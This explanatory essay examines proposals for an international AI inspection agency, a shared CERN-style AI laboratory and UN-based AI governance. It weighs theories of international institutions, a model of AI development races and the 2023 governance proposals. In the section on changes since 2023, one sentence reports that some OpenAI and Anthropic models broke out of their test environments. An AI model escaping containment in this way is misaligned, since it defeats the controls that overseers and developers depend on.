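# Proposals for a Global AI Agency or a Shared AI Laboratory, and the Belief in International Institutions Behind Them

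## What the proposals are and what divides people over them

Most proposals for international control of artificial intelligence (AI) borrow from existing institutions. An international AI agency, nicknamed an "IAEA for AI" after the International Atomic Energy Agency, would be a body of states that sets rules for advanced AI and inspects states and companies to check that they follow them. A shared AI laboratory, or "CERN for AI", would be a research centre that several states fund and govern together, as member states do with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. UN-based governance would run rules, scientific advice or oversight through the United Nations and open them to all its members. All three mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models.

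Opponents want nations to keep control. They disagree with supporters about AI itself, for instance about how dangerous it is and whether anyone could verify a promise to restrain it. The two sides also disagree about international institutions, a debate that began long before large language models existed. Telling the two disagreements apart is hard without knowing what those institutions can do.

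### The IAEA, CERN and the United Nations

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Its Statute gives it the jobs of spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensuring that its help does not serve military purposes, and the two are in tension. Its best-known work, inspections, rests largely on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, to verify that they keep this promise.

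A state declares its nuclear material and activities, and the IAEA verifies that the declaration is both correct and complete, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. On site, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, inspectors compare a plant's operating records with the state's reports, measure the stock of nuclear material, take environmental samples, and install cameras and tamper-proof seals. At routine inspections, they can visit only agreed points through which the material should flow. A state may also sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two hours', so that they can look for undeclared activities. More than 140 states have safeguards agreements of some kind.

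If IAEA inspectors find a breach, they tell the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of member states that includes those most advanced in nuclear technology. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and must also report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials and suspend a persistent offender's membership rights, but a state that wants no help from the agency has little to fear from these penalties. The agency therefore does verification (checking whether a state or company keeps an agreement) and leaves most of the enforcement (imposing consequences for a detected breach) to others.

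Reports of this kind are rare. VCDNP (2022), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year. In September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report its resolutions on Iran to the Security Council (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia and China voted against but could not stop the report, because no member of the Board has a veto. Both can still stop the Security Council from acting on it.

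CERN has no inspection role. According to CERN's *Our Member States*, twelve European states signed its founding convention in 1953, and 25 states now run it. Each sends two delegates to the governing Council, one for its government and one for its scientists, and has one vote regardless of how much it contributes. Most decisions need only a simple majority, though CERN's *Our Governance* describes a practice of seeking near-unanimity. The Council appoints the Director-General and controls the programme and the budget. Contributions are based on national income. Under CERN's scale for 2026, member states contribute about 1.23 billion Swiss francs in total, of which Germany pays 20.4 percent and Estonia 0.17 percent.

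The limits on CERN matter as much for the comparison with AI. Its *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* (1953) confines the laboratory to pure science and closely related research, bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Members can withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security, and they can leave by giving notice. CERN has no authority over physicists' work in other laboratories.

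All 193 UN members have one vote each in the General Assembly, and none has a veto, according to Better World Campaign's *UN, Explained*. Outside internal matters such as the budget, the Assembly can only make recommendations. It can create new bodies, but it cannot oblige states to obey them. The Security Council has fifteen members, and under the Charter of the United Nations all member states agree to carry out its decisions. The Council can declare a threat to the peace, order economic sanctions and, if those are not enough, use force. Such decisions need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block them. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. This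 is a problem for governing AI because the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI companies, both hold a veto.

### Three designs for AI

The most cited design is an inspection agency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pointed to the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023, as the historian Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. States would declare relevant activity on their territory, inspectors would check the declarations, and breaches would go to a political body. It is less obvious what inspectors would count than it is with uranium, but one answer is compute, meaning the processing power used to train and run AI models and the chips that supply it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry of chips to the accounting of nuclear material, the monitoring of electricity use to environmental sampling, and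 controls on the chip supply chain to restrictions on enrichment. States would lose the right to keep foreign inspectors out of their data centres and, where the agency's rules were binding, the right to set laxer ones. Companies would lose some secrecy about what they train and how, and in a strict version they would also need permission before training a model above some limit. The NPT's inspection duty falls on states that do not have the bomb, whereas an AI agency would achieve little unless it inspected the states leading in AI.

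A shared laboratory, at least in its common form, would take less from states and companies than an agency would. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called for a project modelled on CERN. According to an essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, such a laboratory would need its own data centres, secure funding, and privileged access to companies' models and training data. Supporters differ over whether it should build AI systems or only study how to make them safe. Member states would give up money and the sole say over how to spend it. Companies would give up very little unless a law forced them to open their models. A safety laboratory would depend on companies for information, according to the essay, because it would probably not control the most capable systems itself. If the members also forbade anyone else to train frontier models, the laboratory would hold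 a monopoly, companies would lose a large part of their business, and somebody would have to inspect data centres to verify the ban, which would again require an agency.

Proposals for UN-based governance range most widely, from advice to binding law. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. Neither takes any power from a state or a company. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, urging members to develop a multilateral framework within a year and put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). How much that would constrain states depends on its legal form. A treaty binds the states that join it and reaches companies through those states' own laws. A binding Security Council decision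 would apply to every UN member, but any of the five permanent members could block it.

The designs overlap, and there are others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a catalogue by Maas and Villalobos of seven institutional models for AI. It also cites Robinson's plan for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the UN would convene and which would be created by 2028 through talks between Washington and Beijing. Robinson's plan combines an inspection agency with UN-based governance. People can also support one design and distrust another. For example, a physicist who admires CERN may not want an inspection agency.

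### Internationalism and its neighbours

Four terms for political outlooks recur in this debate, and people often confuse them. Internationalism is the view that states should solve common problems together, even if this means giving up some sovereignty. Cosmopolitanism is the moral claim that every person counts equally whatever their nationality, along with the political views built on it. Multilateralism is cooperation among many states under general rules that bind them all. Sovereigntism is the view that binding authority should stay with nations and their own governments.

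China supports both national sovereignty and a UN role in governing AI, so the debate does not simply divide the UN's supporters from defenders of sovereignty. At the launch of the Global Dialogue, China's deputy foreign minister, Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, set out five principles for governing AI. The first was sovereign equality, and the third, multilateralism, included support for the UN as the "main channel". In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023, China supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. The government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of 2025 lists respect for national sovereignty among its aims.

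This is consistent. The UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of members and gives the organisation no right to intervene in essentially domestic matters, except through Security Council enforcement. The General Assembly cannot compel China, and China has a veto in the Security Council. A government that fears rules written by Washington and a few allies can protect its sovereignty by moving the discussion to the UN, where it has a vote and many potential partners. It is unclear from the speech whether it would then let inspectors into its data centres. A cosmopolitan, meanwhile, may have doubts about the UN, because an Assembly in which India and Tuvalu have one vote each is hard to justify if persons are what count.

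Support for the UN's role in AI reveals little about what a person or government believes. Some supporters may want to impose binding rules on states, while others may want to keep powerful states from imposing rules on everyone else.

### Facts about AI and beliefs about institutions

Support for these designs may rest on facts about AI, on a belief about international institutions in general, or on both. An AI-specific reason is one that would lose its force if some fact about AI were different. A general prior is a belief about international institutions that someone holds before considering AI and independently of any facts about it.

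Actual arguments tend to mix claims about the technology with claims about institutions. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang argues for a treaty-based world AI organisation that would draw on both the IAEA and CERN. The essay begins with the technology: a model trained in Silicon Valley can be at work in Nairobi within seconds, so no single state can regulate it effectively. This reason would fail if models could not cross borders. The essay closes with a claim that could also be made about fisheries, that institutions make agreements easier to reach, supply reliable information and lock in commitments. The argument needs both claims, because the speed at which a model crosses borders shows that states share a problem but not that an organisation would solve it.

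Sceptics show the same mixture. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent. This doubt is specific to AI, and a good enough measuring technique would remove it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council in September 2026 against a drift "toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). His objection was, at least on its face, about who should govern, whatever the technology.

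Analogies are harder to sort because they combine judgements about institutions with judgements about AI. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" assume that the IAEA has worked well enough to copy, and that AI resembles nuclear technology in the respects that made the IAEA work. Röhrlich observes that ever since states founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865, every major new technology, from civil aviation to stem cells, has prompted calls for new international laws and organisations. Perhaps people reach for the same remedy out of habit. Or perhaps these technologies really did create problems that crossed borders, in which case the habit is reasonable.

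People can reasonably judge these proposals by their general view of international institutions. Someone who has watched such bodies succeed or fail for decades has learned something worth using, even though the technology is new. But the evidence that should change a general view differs from the evidence that should settle a specific doubt. A breakthrough in tracking AI chips should sway someone whose doubts are about verification, but it should have little effect on someone who thinks international agencies always end up serving their strongest members.

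Several kinds of evidence can help separate the two. Theory, the proposals and their opponents' writings show which reasons people give, and the record of earlier institutions shows how much general confidence or distrust they have earned. Surveys and experiments can test whether the people who favour an AI agency are mostly those who already trusted the UN. The conduct of states up to December 2026 shows what governments accept once an agreement would constrain them.

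## Theory: general arguments for international institutions and arguments from the nature of AI

People argued for international institutions long before AI existed. Immanuel Kant published a plan for a league of states in 1795, and by the mid-1990s political scientists had worked out most of the positions they still hold on whether such bodies change what states do. Arguments from the nature of AI are much more recent. A well-known formal one, a 2013 model of a race between development teams, gives reasons to fear an AI race but doesn't include an international institution, so anyone who uses it to support one has to take the rest of the case from the older theories.

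### Leagues, world government and world citizens

In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant compares states to people living without a government. Even when nobody is fighting, a neighbour who obeys no law is a standing threat. People escape this condition by submitting to common laws, but states refuse to, because each takes pride in having nobody above it. They settle their quarrels by war instead, and the stronger side wins whether or not it is right.

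Kant's remedy starts with a republican constitution in each state, by which he means representative government in which those who make the laws do not also execute them. He argues that citizens will hesitate to start a war that they would have to fight, pay for and repair the damage from, whereas a monarch who treats the state as his property can go to war without giving up pleasures such as hunting. The republics should then form a federation that aims to end all wars, rather than just one as a peace treaty does. The federation would have no power to force laws on its members. Kant expected it to grow from one powerful republic as other states joined.

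Kant argues that reason points towards a world republic whose laws all states must obey. Because states will not accept one, he proposes a league of states as a substitute, though war may always break out under it. He also feared that a world monarchy would turn into despotism, a warning that sovereigntists still use. His argument can therefore support an AI agency based on a mutual promise among states, but it gives little guidance on what to do when a member breaks that promise.

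The world federalists of the 1940s wanted a world government with authority over nations. One of the movement's most widely read books was *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), by the Hungarian-born publicist Emery Reves. He argued that war breaks out wherever sovereign groups, whether tribes, cities or nations, meet with no law above them, and that it stops when a higher government makes law for both sides. On this view, a league of sovereign states, including the new United Nations, would repeat the mistake of leaving nations with no law above them. Albert Einstein recommended the book that autumn, and in 1947 several American groups merged to form the United World Federalists.

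Many federalists gave the atomic bomb as their reason for supporting world government. But Reves's book came out in June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, so its argument cannot have rested on the bomb. The new weapon made an existing conclusion seem urgent. Similarly, some people who now say that AI requires world government may have supported it even without AI, and it takes some care to find out which ones.

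Later theorists begin with the individual. Archibugi and Held, in *Cosmopolitan Democracy* (2011), want democratic government at every level, including the global one, and want citizens to take part in world politics independently of their own governments. They propose a world parliamentary assembly similar in composition to the European Parliament. It would probably start as a forum without real powers and concentrate on issues such as the environment and grave violations of human rights. They also want to make the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice compulsory. At present a state can usually avoid a case by withholding its consent, although 66 states had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance when Archibugi and Held wrote.

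Archibugi and Held are wary of giving supranational bodies more power to coerce. They expect compliance to depend largely on reputation, since a government would damage its standing more, at home and abroad, by breaking rules that the world's citizens had endorsed. They call the results so far "very modest". Governments, including democratic ones, resist losing sovereignty, and the International Criminal Court has mostly pursued suspects whom no great power protects.

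Their critics object for different reasons. Archibugi and Held say that Robert Dahl, David Miller and others think democracy beyond the state is premature, naive or dangerous. Allen Buchanan, Robert Keohane and Andrew Moravcsik want international organisations to be more accountable but see no need for a world parliament. So a person can believe strongly in international institutions and still reject the cosmopolitan programme.

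### Institutions as suppliers of information

Keohane's theory requires much less of states than Kant's or Reves's. It assumes that they are self-interested and that no world government will appear. *International Institutions* (Keohane 1998) defines international institutions as the rules that govern parts of world politics and the organisations that help to carry them out. The puzzle is why self-interested states would build anything so permanent when they could strike a deal whenever they needed one.

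*The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane 1982) takes its answer from economics. Ronald Coase had shown that people who harm one another can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if the law makes clear who is liable, everyone has perfect information and bargaining costs nothing. World politics never meets these conditions, so states miss agreements that would benefit them all. An institution is worth having if it brings them closer to any of the three conditions. Keohane thinks institutions do little to establish legal liability, since nobody can reliably enforce it, but do more to lower bargaining costs and improve information.

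States waste effort when they negotiate separately over many linked issues. For example, a government may be unable to cut tariffs on industrial goods until others cut theirs on food. With a standing framework, states do not have to agree on procedure each time, and a state can concede on one issue in return for a gain on another. Where issues are few and unconnected, Keohane expects one-off agreements to be enough. By this reasoning, the case for a permanent AI body is stronger if chips, military use, model safety and trade turn out to be hard to negotiate separately.

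Poor information can prevent a deal. A buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one may refuse to buy either. Similarly, a government that cannot tell whether a rival is using a data centre to forecast the weather or to train a dangerous model may refuse an agreement that both sides would have kept. Keohane adds that some governments sign in bad faith and others promise more than they can deliver, so states have reason to want a body that can tell them which partners to rely on.

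He also notes a self-selection problem relevant to a shared AI laboratory. Weak states have much to gain from pooled research and little to contribute, so they are keener to join than strong states, but the project fails without strong states.

Keohane claims little for the power of international institutions to enforce agreements. He compares them to contracts between parties who expect to go on dealing with each other, and says that states often bend or renegotiate the rules and that any sanctions have to come from the members. His theory explains what an institution can do for states that already want to cooperate, so it doesn't explain where a general prior in favour of international institutions comes from. Nor can it account for why, as he writes, internationalists in the United States have been drawn to international organisations while isolationists and nationalists have not.

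### Do institutions only mirror power?

*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) is the best-known attack on this theory. John Mearsheimer is a realist, so he explains world politics mainly by the distribution of power among states. In his view, states have no authority above them, they all have some means of attacking one another, and none can be certain what the others intend. A state that wants to survive therefore fears the others, relies on itself and tries to become stronger than they are. The most powerful states design institutions to keep or increase their share of power. Mearsheimer uses NATO as his example. He grants that it helped prevent a third world war, but argues that the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union kept the peace, and that Washington used NATO to manage its side of that balance.

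Mearsheimer gives a fair account of the theory he opposes. Suppose two states would both gain from an agreement, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. An institution can help by convincing a potential cheater that others will catch it, punish it at once and refuse to cooperate with it later. Repeated dealings give the victim a chance to retaliate. Links between issues let it retaliate on another issue, and monitoring gives it early warning of cheating.

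He has two main objections. First, in military affairs the victim of cheating may not survive to retaliate, so cooperating until the other side defects is too risky. Second, even if nobody could cheat, states would still worry about relative gains, because a partner that gained more than they did could turn the difference into military strength. He cites Stephen Krasner's research on international communications, where governments worried a great deal about the division of gains and hardly at all about cheating. He concludes that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior".

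In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) reply that governments would hardly put so much money and prestige into NATO, the European Union and the world trade system if these made no difference. They agree that institutions grow out of power and interests, but claim that whether an institution exists still matters when power and interests are held equal. They also reject the idea that the theory applies only to economics. Realists say that a state must prepare for the worst because it cannot know what others intend. If so, Keohane and Martin argue, better information should be worth even more in security than in trade, because it lets a state drop some of its most burdensome precautions.

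They answer that the worry about relative gains is weaker when the total benefit of cooperation is large, when more than two states are involved, and when military technology favours defence. Institutions can also show members how the gains are being shared. Where several agreements are possible and states prefer different ones, an institution can help them settle on one.

Their evidence includes Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea. Compliance depended on the kind of rule, and new rules on the tanks ships could use sharply reduced deliberate oil discharges, probably because an inspector in port can see a tanker's equipment, while few people see what it pumps out in mid-ocean. They also cite Lisa Martin's work on the Falklands War of 1982. European Community members joined Britain's sanctions on Argentina early, partly because the Community allowed them to tie the sanctions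 to the argument over budget contributions. The United States, outside the Community, waited until fighting had begun, and Japan did little. The case matters for enforcement because the institution led other states to impose sanctions they might otherwise have avoided.

The political scientist John Gerard Ruggie also answered Mearsheimer, pointing out that American policymakers after the Second World War pursued institutional aims through the UN, NATO and European unification while realists opposed them. This is decent evidence that the policymakers believed in institutions, but not that the institutions worked.

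Neither side won the debate outright. Keohane and Martin admit that an institution's effect is hard to isolate, because researchers can rarely watch an institution change while everything else stays the same. They also admit that institutions are useless between two states whose interests conflict completely. Mearsheimer accepts that rivals sometimes reach agreements that match the distribution of power and deal with cheating, as the superpowers did on nuclear arms.

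The more careful versions of both theories therefore imply that the prospects of an AI agreement depend on circumstances. Some of these look unfavorable, since the leading companies are concentrated in two rival states and a lead in AI may bring military advantage. But if a badly made system could harm everyone, both states share an interest in avoiding it despite their rivalry. The size of that shared interest depends on facts about AI that cannot be derived from a theory of institutions.

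### The argument from racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models that situation. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

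A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − h, where h is enmity (e in the paper). If h = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if h = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, the abler team usually wins whatever the others do about safety, but when μ is low, skimping on safety can decide the race.

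Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. The calculation is short if the n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − h), so the difference is sh, and the expected benefit of the cut is εsh/μ. Against this, the team had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, at an expected cost of ε/n. The team stops cutting when benefit and cost are equal, which gives

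s = μ/(hn).

If μ is at least as large as hn, every team chooses complete safety and the race is harmless. People who cite the model tend to leave this case out.

In one of the other two cases, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take risks to make up for their weakness. In the other, every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and the leader takes fewer precautions the smaller its lead over the runner-up. The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ = 2.

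| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, h = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, h = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, h = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, h = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Nobody has measured μ or h for real companies, so these figures indicate the direction of the effects but are not forecasts. Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, except that they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first. With μ = 5 and h = 0.5, for instance, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

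Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams have no information about capabilities, and when enmity is at its highest, full information is the most dangerous. (The order of the last two columns can reverse when both enmity and μ are low.) This is compatible with Keohane's view that better information is the main thing institutions provide, because he means information about whether a partner is keeping its word, whereas the racing teams learn who is ahead. An inspector who reports only that a laboratory has followed the safety rules gives the reassurance Keohane has in mind, but one who also reports how capable its newest model is may tell the second-placed team that it has almost caught up. An AI agency would have to report compliance without revealing capability, which could be difficult if the same records contain both.

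Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging teams into joint projects. Merging teams favours a shared laboratory more directly than an inspection agency, provided that the teams that join stop racing. If the new laboratory competes with the existing ones, it adds another team to the race. They also mention agreements that would let teams move away from the equilibrium together, but the model doesn't include a way for teams to make such an agreement or check that others keep it.

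The model also does not include countries. If all the leading teams worked under one government, that government could slow them down with an ordinary law. The argument for an international body depends on the fact that they work under at least two governments. It also depends on the belief that states can bind one another, which is not part of the model.

The argument also depends on there being a large advantage to finishing first, which Armstrong and colleagues simply assume, and on safety precautions slowing development. If precautions made a system more useful to customers and no slower to build, a team could not gain by skimping on them, and the pressure to do so would disappear.

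### When would a state keep its promise?

The missing step, from a dangerous race to an agreement that restrains it, can be reduced to two probabilities. Suppose states have agreed to limit the training of AI models. To keep the arithmetic simple, let complying be worth 0. Cheating gains a state 10 if it goes unpunished and costs it 30 if others punish it. These numbers are invented. Inspectors detect a breach with probability d, and other states punish a detected breach with probability e. The cheater therefore suffers punishment with probability d × e, and the expected value of cheating is

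10(1 − de) − 30de = 10 − 40de.

Cheating leaves a state worse off only if this is negative, which requires de to be above 0.25. If the inspectors are very good, d might be 0.9. If e is 0.2, cheating is then worth 10 − 7.2 = 2.8, and a calculating state cheats. If e is 0.5, with the same inspectors and equipment, cheating is worth 10 − 18 = −8, and the state complies.

Detection and punishment can make up for each other's weaknesses only within limits. When e is 0.2, better detection cannot save the agreement, because cheating is still worth 2 even with perfect inspectors (d = 1). By the same arithmetic, the agreement fails if inspectors find only one breach in five, however determined the enforcers are.

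The chance of detecting a breach, d, depends mostly on facts about AI. If training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in a few huge buildings, outsiders can probably find it. If developers can get the same result with scattered hardware, or by improving an existing model with little extra compute, a breach is easier to hide. Engineers can study these questions. Politics also affects d, because inspectors can detect little in a country that keeps them out.

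The value of e depends on what happens after the inspectors report. A political body has to agree that the breach took place, and then states have to penalize the offender and keep doing so even when it hurts their own trade. If the offender has a veto in the UN Security Council, the other states must act outside it. Estimates of e rest mostly on beliefs about how states and institutions behave. Mearsheimer would presumably give a low estimate for a great power. Keohane and Martin would ask whether the agreement was tied to other things the offender wanted, as the Falklands sanctions were tied to the European budget.

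Some facts about AI also affect e, the chance that a detected breach is punished. If a few firms make the machines needed for advanced chips, their governments can punish an offender by cutting off supplies. If AI gave the cheater a decisive military lead, the others might not dare to punish it, and the gain from cheating would also be larger. Cheating is no longer worthwhile when de, the chance of detection times the chance of punishment, exceeds the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If the gain rises from 10 to 100 and the loss stays at 30, this threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.77. With d at 0.9, more than 85 percent of detected breaches would then have to be punished. A large prize and bitter rivals, which make the race dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, therefore also make an agreement harder to maintain.

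Two people can read the same report on tracking chips, agree that d is about 0.9, and still disagree about an AI agency because one puts e at 0.2 and the other at 0.5.

### Three tests for an argument

Most authors do not say whether they are reasoning from the nature of AI or from a general belief about international institutions, but their arguments usually contain clues. One test is to replace AI with another technology and see whether the argument still works. The legal scholar Huang's claim that institutions lock in commitments also works for other technologies, so it expresses a general belief.

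The racing argument is harder to classify. Armstrong and colleagues say that their model also fits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage, and Kant similarly argued that standing armies alarm neighbouring states and set off endless competition. Yet the argument fails for solar panels, since a firm that makes them carelessly does not put the whole world at risk. It works only for technologies with certain features, and whether AI has those features is a question of fact. The argument therefore gives a reason specific to AI, even though it also covers other cases. Replacing AI with another technology is a fair test only if that technology lacks the feature the argument relies on. If the replacement were nuclear weapons, almost any argument about danger would look general.

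It also helps to ask whether the author would drop the argument if a stated fact about AI changed. Would a sceptic who cites the difficulty of verification change their mind if engineers solved it? Would a supporter who says that the speed of AI progress makes an agency urgent change their recommendation if progress stopped for ten years?

Authors seldom answer such questions in print, but later events sometimes reveal the answer. In 1990 Mearsheimer expected NATO and the European Community to weaken once the Soviet threat had gone, and thought NATO might break up. Keohane and Martin point out that by 1995 both were taking in new members or preparing to, and they complain that he had meanwhile moved to a broader claim that was harder to disprove. They are his opponents in this debate, and Mearsheimer did say in 1994 that NATO could survive by reconstituting itself. Still, when a fact changes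 and the conclusion stays the same, that suggests the conclusion did not depend on the fact.

A third clue is whether the author backs similar bodies on every issue. Reves wanted government above the nation for all purposes, and Archibugi and Held want democratic world institutions for the environment, human rights and much else. If any of them proposed an AI agency, we would learn little about AI from it. We would learn more if a lifelong critic of the UN called for international inspectors only for AI, or if a supporter of world courts and climate treaties argued that AI should be left to national governments.

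This clue concerns the person more than the argument, and it can mislead. Someone who supports international bodies for trade, climate and AI may have examined each case and found a good reason every time, and someone who opposes all three may have been just as careful. An author with a strong general prior can also produce an excellent AI-specific argument, which readers should judge by its facts. The first two tests therefore deserve more weight in evaluating a case, while the author's consistency matters more in explaining why a particular person finds it convincing.

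### Why a general belief can be good evidence

Nobody has run an AI agency, so the sensible starting point for judging a proposed one is a base rate, the proportion of successes among comparable cases. A bank considering a loan to a new restaurant likewise starts with how restaurants generally do, then looks at the menu and location.

A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of reason combine. One person has concluded from history that 60 percent of international inspection bodies work, and another that 20 percent do. Both then learn that AI capabilities are hard to measure, and both think such a difficulty is three times as common among bodies that fail as among bodies that work. The first person's estimate of the chance of success falls from 60 percent (odds of 3 to 2) to 33 percent (1 to 2), and the second person's falls from 20 percent (1 to 4) to about 8 percent (1 to 12). Neither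 has made a mistake in reasoning, and both gave the fact about AI the same weight, so they would have to discuss their readings of history to get closer to agreement.

A base rate can mislead, however, because it depends on which cases count as comparable. A list headed by the IAEA will look different from one headed by the League of Nations. Selection can also bias the rate. States tend to create institutions where they already want to cooperate, as Keohane's theory implies, so a high success rate may partly reflect easy problems. If AI is a hard problem, the rate for institutions in general will overstate an AI agency's chances of success. The opposite bias is also possible, because states sometimes hand an institution a conflict that they have failed to settle themselves, and its failure is then weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere. It is more useful to compare what happened with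 an institution to what would have happened without it, but that is much harder to establish.

People also try to discredit a general belief by explaining where it came from, as Mearsheimer does at the end of his article. He suggests that institutions attract American scholars and officials because Americans dislike realism. In his account, they dislike it because it is pessimistic, treats war as a normal activity of states, does not distinguish good states from bad ones, and clashes with a long national tradition of condemning power politics, while institutionalist theories fit what they would like to believe. He calls these remarks speculative and offers them only after arguing on other grounds that the theories are wrong.

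Keohane and Martin reply that this delusion would be strange, because realists have had so much influence on policy and themselves expect states to calculate rationally. They say Mearsheimer should produce evidence that leaders are deluded. Even if he did, it would not settle whether institutions work. Someone who trusts the UN because their parents worked for it may still be correct, as may a realist who learned pessimism about great powers from a teacher.

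The origin of a belief affects how much weight other people should give it. If a diplomat would have trusted international bodies whatever their record, that trust is no evidence about the record. Similarly, a thousand delegates who learned the same view in the same schools don't provide a thousand independent judgments, and neither do a thousand voters who distrust the UN because their party does. In both cases, people can still check the record directly.

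## Proposals for an inspection agency

Three texts from mid-2023 contain most of the ideas behind later proposals for an AI agency. They base their case mainly on the technology, arguing that advanced AI may endanger every country at once and that the hardware needed to train it is bulky enough to monitor. They differ more on why states would accept an agency and what would happen to states that defied it.

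### Three proposals from 2023

The shortest proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought that within ten years AI systems could conceivably outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build such systems. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Projects below the threshold would need no licence. The authority would deal only with existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), leaving countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

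Altman and his co-authors also explain why they did not propose stopping the development of superintelligence. They say that the cost of building it falls every year, that the number of builders is growing fast, and that stopping them all would take something like global surveillance, which might still fail. The first two trends would also make an inspection agency's work harder, which they do not discuss.

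Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, are more cautious. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. One of the four institutions they describe, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. In the least intrusive form of monitoring, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A more intrusive agency would check whether each state had adopted good enough rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for aviation. The most intrusive would detect and inspect large data centres, roughly as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expect states to find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

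They think such an organisation may be valuable if advanced AI creates global risks of misuse and accident, and if countries cannot protect themselves with their own technical measures. They consider adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides "highly difficult" but add that the major powers might share an interest in safe systems.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the middle degree of monitoring. An International AI Organization would certify states, leaving firms and AI projects to national regulators. Other states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. The plan does not cover military AI.

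### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 OpenAI considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. By September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that some of their models had broken out of test environments, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote that month that voluntary self-regulation by AI companies was "nowhere near sufficient".

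National rules moved the other way in at least one important country. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, but a second order revoked it in January 2025. The European Union kept its own threshold. Altman's position also seems to have shifted. Chesterman and Hall (2026) report in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that in July 2026 he called for a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum of governments, technical experts and others. They complain that his article leaves out the UN.

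The revoked order mattered to one of the most detailed plans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts from national rules that already existed or seemed to be on their way. An International AI Agency would align these rules and monitor them. A Secure Chips Agreement would then put pressure on countries by allowing only those that complied with the agency's safeguards to import the most advanced chips. Belfield expected this to take years or decades and to grow out of cooperation among American allies.

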